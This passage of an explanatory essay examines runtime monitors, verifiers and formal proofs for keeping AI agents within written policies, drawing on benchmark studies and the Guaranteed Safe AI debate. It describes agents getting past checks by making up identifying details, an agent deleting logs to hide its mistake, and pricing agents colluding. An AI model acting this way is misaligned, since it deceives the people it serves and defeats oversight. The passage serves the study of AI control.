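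- In the airline tasks, the share of violating writes fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116).
- In the retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

These are large improvements, but neither eliminates violations. The same team produced both rule sets, so a clause they misunderstood could be wrong in both. The starting violation rate also depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single confirmation can cover a batch of changes, 36.8% of the unguarded airline writes were violations, not 66.3%. Conformance scores from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark.

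With the gate, agents made about two-thirds fewer writes in the airline tasks, but their success rate didn't fall. This is consistent with many of those tasks calling for a refusal. In the retail tasks, the number of writes barely changed, so most of the improvement must have come from agents replacing bad writes with good ones.

Sankar and colleagues had a language model read each conversation and flag any executed call that broke the written policy, including clauses that nobody had formalized. No agent under their monitor executed a call that the formal rules forbid, but the language model still flagged 5.6% of conversations when the monitor only refused calls and 6.5% when it also gave reasons, compared with 9.7% without a monitor.

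By this measure, full formal compliance removed less than half of the apparent violations. The judge was also one of the five models under test, and it can overlook records that the monitor had checked, so some of its flags are surely mistakes. But the formal rules cover only the parts of the policy that software can enforce on tool calls, so some violations should remain even if every formula is correct.

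### The "verifier tax"

In the ten-task example, the agent recovered from one of its two blocked cancellations. If agents rarely recovered, a guard would prevent harm but produce few safe successes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked alone, with an added planner and verifier, or with a verifier that also had the policy's safety rules. The verifier was the same language model under a different prompt.

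In the study mentioned earlier, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant calls, but safe success stayed below 5% in every setting except one, where it was 5.3%. In most of the remaining breaches, an agent got past a requirement by making up identifying details.

This study's results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues list it as evidence that it does. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier. Adding the verifier with the safety rules left it unchanged in one of the four comparisons and raised it by at most four points in the other three. Raw completion changed little, apart from a drop from 28.7% to 25.3% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

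The software also accepted an agent's last proposal after three refusals, so enforcement was incomplete. This happened in only 28 runs, however, and ending those runs instead would have changed the success rates by at most 0.3 points. Since the software let so few refused calls through, the verifier must have approved most of the calls that the researchers' audit later counted as breaches. The verifier's main weakness was therefore that it failed to recognize breaches.

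A solver or rule-based monitor might do better here. The value-flow rules described earlier would reject a made-up identifier, however plausible, because no tool returned it. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar programmatic check but didn't test one.

The Agent-C results also suggest that small models can recover from a block. On airline tasks, Qwen3-8B's safe success rose from 12.0% to 39.3% with Agent-C. In the same study, the language-model judge DynaGuard raised Qwen3-32B's conformance on retail tasks from 38% to 77% but cut its safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. So some guards do reduce task completion, and the effect seems to depend heavily on whether the guard's decisions are accurate and leave the agent a way to continue.

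### How certain the figures are

Dantas and colleagues rate nine of the field's main claims with an adapted version of GRADE, a system medical researchers use to judge evidence. Seven get the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the reported figure probably differs substantially from what more and larger studies would find. Those seven include the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains and the claim about the verifier tax. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, often with few models or no released materials.

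The rating needs some interpretation for the 100% figure. Another study that enforced and graded with the same formulas would very likely find 100% again. The results for safe success, cost and agreement with the written policy are much less certain, and could change a good deal with other models, tasks and rule writers.

Errors in the benchmark add more uncertainty. *SABER* found that some of τ-bench's reference answers break the benchmark's policy. In one airline task, the expected solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. An agent whose guard enforced the policy perfectly would fail that task. Such errors capped airline scores at roughly 70%. With corrected tasks and clearer instructions, GPT-5's score without any safeguard rose from 45.3% to 78.9%.

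That difference of 33.6 points is larger than eight of the ten gains in safe success in the first table. Agent-C's airline tests used the original tasks, so its safe success rates of around 40% are weak evidence of how often its agents would serve real customers correctly. Comparisons on the same tasks are more reliable, but even then a guard may be marked down for blocking something the policy actually forbids.

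### How well newer models comply unaided

Newer models have replaced the ones used in Agent-C and Soteria. If the newer models obey a written policy nearly every time, a formal checker would improve compliance less. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to tempt an agent into a violation. The model made violating calls in more than 98% of episodes without the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it made them in 14.8% of episodes in familiar domains and 13.2% in new ones. In a separate setup, a language model trained as a policy guard judged a fixed set of proposed calls and let violations through in 8.2% of episodes in familiar domains and 7.9% in new ones. Ordinary customers would tempt Claude Sonnet 5 less often, so its violation rate in everyday use should be lower.

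*CXBench* (2026) tests customer-service agents in regulated industries and grades the process separately from the outcome. Across seven models, agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of banking runs but reached it by the required process in only 5.7%. In telecommunications and utilities, where the models did best, 26.4% of runs passed on both process and outcome.

Not all of these failures would matter to a customer. In the insurance tasks, one common failure was checking a person's authority to report a claim before reading the policy summary, when the rules required the opposite order. A business might decide that such a rule isn't worth enforcing. If it does want to enforce the rule, a simple monitor that keeps the trace can block the authority check until the agent has read the summary, because the rule has the same form as R2.

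## Whether checking can cover open-ended autonomous agents

Most of the agents described so far have a dozen or so tools, a written policy and a conversation that ends within minutes. Suppose the airline also asks an agent to find out why its booking site is slow and to fix the problem. This agent gets a command line, a browser and an email account, and it works for two days. It has norms too:

- Do not read passengers' payment data.
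- Do not change the live database without an engineer's approval.
- Run the tests before deploying new code.
- Do not harm anyone else's systems.

The claim to test is that the methods that work for the service desk can also govern this agent.

### Tasks that last for days

Agents can now do much longer tasks than anyone has formally verified. The verified systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds. The agent also can't list most of these actions in advance, because later actions depend on what it finds earlier in the task.

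One remedy is to split the job into modules with contracts, like Soteria's sub-plans. If each step can turn out two ways, a 300-step plan has about 10⁹⁰ possible runs, while fifteen separate modules of 20 steps have about 16 million in total. The agent can draft and verify each module when it reaches it. But verifying one module doesn't show that the rest of the job can be completed compliantly, unless the contracts carry forward everything the later norms depend on.

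Another remedy is to check only a few steps ahead and keep a fallback. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design from control engineering that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one. The verifier only has to show that after the next two steps, the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If it can't, the trusted controller takes over immediately. For the booking site, the trusted controller could be a script that restores yesterday's version and calls an engineer. The script can undo a bad code change, but it can't recall an email or a leaked file, so those actions need a separate check.

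A longer run adds little work for a monitor that checks each step. To enforce "run the tests before deploying", the monitor only has to store whether the current version has passed, however many calls the agent makes. But errors accumulate. If the software has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a fact wrong on each call, the chance of at least one error is about 3% in a 30-call conversation and 95% in a 3,000-call job.

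A monitor can also estimate upcoming risks without a plan to check. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey, uses past runs to learn how likely the agent's current state is to lead to a violation. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The method needs records of many similar runs, which the airline wouldn't have for an unusual repair.

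### Workflows that developers draw in advance

Some agents do follow a fixed graph. In frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, developers specify which step can follow which, and language models carry out some of the steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from the framework and checks it before deployment. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The program finds the dead end and returns the path that leads to it.

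The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes, which is far larger than the limit of 30 actions. That timing covers only structural faults such as dead ends. The 18 workflows in the main test had 5 to 12 nodes, and the researchers wrote them to include typical faults. The test found structural defects in 5 workflows and no human approval step in 10, but these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. The researchers tested rules about the order of steps on these small workflows, where the search never had to examine more than 24 combinations of graph node and automaton state. The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so larger graphs would probably be manageable too.

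The more serious limit is that a single node can contain a lot of work the program can't check. The airline's repair job could be a graph with four nodes: diagnose, fix, get approval, deploy. The program can prove that every path to "deploy" goes through "get approval", but it can't examine what the agent does during "fix", which might take a day and a thousand commands. If the framework lets agents add steps while they work, someone also has to check the new graph.

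Even on a small graph, a check is only useful if its rule is correct. One of the 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote is meant to ensure that people approve deployments. As listed, it requires an approval *after* each deployment, so an agent could deploy before anyone approves. The default check for human oversight is also weak, since it passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere. The airline would need the optional version, which tests every path to a sensitive tool.

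### Commands that can do almost anything

A developer can describe the cancellation tool's effects in a line or two because it does only one thing. A command-line tool runs whatever commands the agent gives it, so an accurate contract would have to allow for changes to any file the agent can reach. A verifier can prove very little from such a contract.

Checking the text of each command doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule blocks any command that names the payment file:

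```
cat /data/payments.db     blocked
cat /data/*               allowed, but prints the same file
python speed_test.py      allowed, and the script may open the file
```

The checker could read the script as well, but no procedure can determine what every possible program will do. Steve Omohundro, who has argued for provably safe systems, answered this objection in a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. For the airline, that means giving the agent narrower tools and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach:

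| Norm | Weakness of checking commands | A design that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not read payment data | A script can open the file | Leave the file out of the sandbox |
| Do not change the live database without approval | A program can send the change | Give the agent read-only access, plus a tool that requires an engineer's approval |
| Run the tests before deploying | The agent can edit the tests | Have the deployment tool run a protected copy of the tests |
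| Do not harm anyone else's systems | A harmless-looking request can cause damage | Restrict which addresses the agent can contact |

The first three designs enforce their norms whatever the agent types, provided the sandbox and the tools work as intended, so nobody has to predict what a command will do. This makes the airline's agent less flexible, because it can't fix a fault outside its sandbox. Read-only permissions had a similar drawback in Sankar and colleagues' tests.

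The last design covers only part of its norm. Another participant in the same discussion asked how anyone could specify that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. A proof would need to describe every system the program might contact, including faults nobody has found yet. Restricting which addresses the program can contact reduces the number of systems at risk but doesn't prove that the remaining ones are safe.

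### Speech, intent and harm

A record of tool calls doesn't always show clearly whether an agent followed a norm. If the agent emails a supplier, the record contains the recipient and the text. A program can check the recipient against a list. But an email can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so checking the norm "do not mislead the supplier" requires understanding what the text means and what the supplier already knows.

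Formal checks can cover some of what an agent says. AWS's product can test whether a chatbot's statement about parental leave follows from a written policy, because the policy defines what makes the statement true. For other messages, a language model could label each one misleading or acceptable, and a rule could block those labeled misleading. The rule would be exact, but every verdict would depend on the model's label.

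Intent is harder still to check, because the same action can have different motives. An agent might delete a log file to free up disk space or to hide its own mistake, and the trace would be the same. The airline can replace the norm about intent with one about conduct, such as "do not delete a log until the backup service has copied it". This rule is easy to check and prevents this cover-up. But it also blocks some innocent deletions, and an agent that wants to hide a mistake may find another way.

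LlamaFirewall, another system in the survey, checks the model's written reasoning for evidence of intent. It combines this with a detector for manipulative prompts and a scanner for insecure code. According to Dantas and colleagues, the combination reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. The reduction is useful, but it comes with no formal proof, and a model's written reasoning may omit its intent.

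### Plans that are lawful only separately

Suppose the booking site runs on two servers and a norm says that at least one must stay up. Two maintenance agents each have the same sensible plan: check that both servers are running, then stop one for repairs. A verifier that examines either plan alone will accept it. Together, they can take the site down:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Servers running |
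|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks: both are up | | 2 |
| 2 | | Checks: both are up | 2 |
| 3 | Stops server A | | 1 |
| 4 | | Stops server B | **0** |

These four steps can occur in six orders, and four of those orders break the norm. A model checker given both plans would find these violations immediately. But the number of orders grows quickly. Two ten-step plans can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in about 5.6 trillion.

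Model checkers can avoid listing every order, but the joint system still grows with each added agent. Ten agents with ten states each have up to 10 billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking one agent takes time polynomial in the size of its model, while checking several agents together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models. It is harder still to check what a group of agents could bring about by cooperating. No algorithm can do this in every case if the agents can't see each other's state but remember everything they have observed. The two multi-agent studies in the survey avoid these problems by treating all the agents as a single system.

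The airline can often avoid them too by sending every call through one gateway that keeps a joint trace. Just before step 4, the gateway would find only one server running and block the call. It has to handle the check and the shutdown as a single operation, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

A shared gateway requires someone with authority over all the agents. If two airlines' pricing agents learn to match each other's increases, each price may be lawful by itself while both airlines' fares stay high. Neither airline has a trace of both agents' actions, and the norm they might be breaking concerns an understanding between them, which can't be found in any single call.

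### The cost of writing specifications

He and colleagues needed a few hours to formalize each of their domains. A general-purpose agent may have to comply with privacy law, software licences, security policies and supplier contracts, often within the same task. Dantas and colleagues suggest three ways to spread the effort: learning rules from labelled traces, extracting them from regulations, and sharing libraries of specifications. Sharing seems the most practical for norms that many organizations have in common, such as keeping passwords inside the sandbox. It helps less with R1, because another airline's limit may not be 24 hours.

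Recent progress in software verification might suggest that this work will soon take much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to be slow to produce. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

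*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why language models suit writing proofs. A model may write nonsense, but a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds. An error wastes time and computing power but doesn't lead to a false guarantee.

That explains why proofs are getting easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove. In Anthropic's project, much of that had already been decided. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 programs that developers already used for fuzz testing, which means running code on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz testing shows only that a program hasn't crashed so far, while the proofs establish that it can't crash on any input under 64 MB, within a model of a RISC-V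 processor and Linux.

"Does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it means the same thing for every library and a model of the processor defines it exactly. The compiled code is also fixed and available in full. An agent's conduct has none of these advantages. R2 applies to one airline's cancellations, "flown" depends on records from the airport, and the agent chooses its next action as it goes. Even for code, the specification leaves out a lot, since an image library that turned every photo green would pass if it never crashed.

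The result still matters for agents that write code, because the airline can check what the agent produces as well as how it behaves. It could refuse to deploy a new component unless the agent supplies a proof that the component can't crash or write outside its own folder. Omohundro recommends this approach, in which an untrusted AI proposes a design with a proof and a trusted program checks the proof. The airline then needs to know much less about how the agent spent its two days, though it still needs rules for the emails the agent sent in that time.

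### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

A wider research programme would extend such proofs from code to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts what could happen after an action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks proposed actions against both. Ammann, a co-author, explains that the AI's outputs would have to pass through this system before affecting the world. Soteria has the same structure on a small scale, with tool contracts as its world model.

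Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough for checking to cover open-ended agents. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

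Dickson also doubts that researchers could collect enough data. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, they would need to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, minimal cell. Google researchers later mapped a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. It has to include everything that might happen, but it may also include things that can't. This approach is called sound overapproximation. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the limit is 60. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful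 gene therapies.

This answers part of the objection. The method rules out some harmless actions to be certain of ruling out harmful ones, as the rule about deleting logs does. But that certainty covers only the kind of harm in the model. Dickson had also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells, and a test for viral entry wouldn't detect those. Researchers also have to show that the overapproximation includes every possibility, which is hard for systems they don't fully understand. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called the idea that such approximations are feasible "risible" but supported runtime monitoring.

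Some of the disagreement is about what the programme is meant to guarantee. Dickson describes its supporters as seeking proofs that complex systems will fail 0% of the time. Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that the original paper allows specifications with probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of harm. That makes the goal more modest, but a proved limit of 1% still depends on the model's probabilities being correct.

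The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help with modelling the world. Dickson accepts that it will help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help much with modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, while people review the results. Anthropic's project supports the view, which both sides accept, that AI will help with proofs. It doesn't test their disagreement about modelling, because a processor is much easier to model than a virus or a customer.

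A later critic, Young, argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that safety by specification faces theoretical as well as practical barriers. One result is that an AI system's task of verifying the meaning of its own behaviour is NP-complete even in simplified forms. However, solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice. For the airline's agent, the gap between a formula and what people meant by it is a more immediate problem.

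The two sides are closer on where formal methods belong. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann considers the programme well suited to power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, and poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. A reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks that people could verify. The airline can confine the booking-site agent's code changes to a sandbox and require proofs about the result, but it has no comparable way to prove that the agent's email to a supplier is honest.
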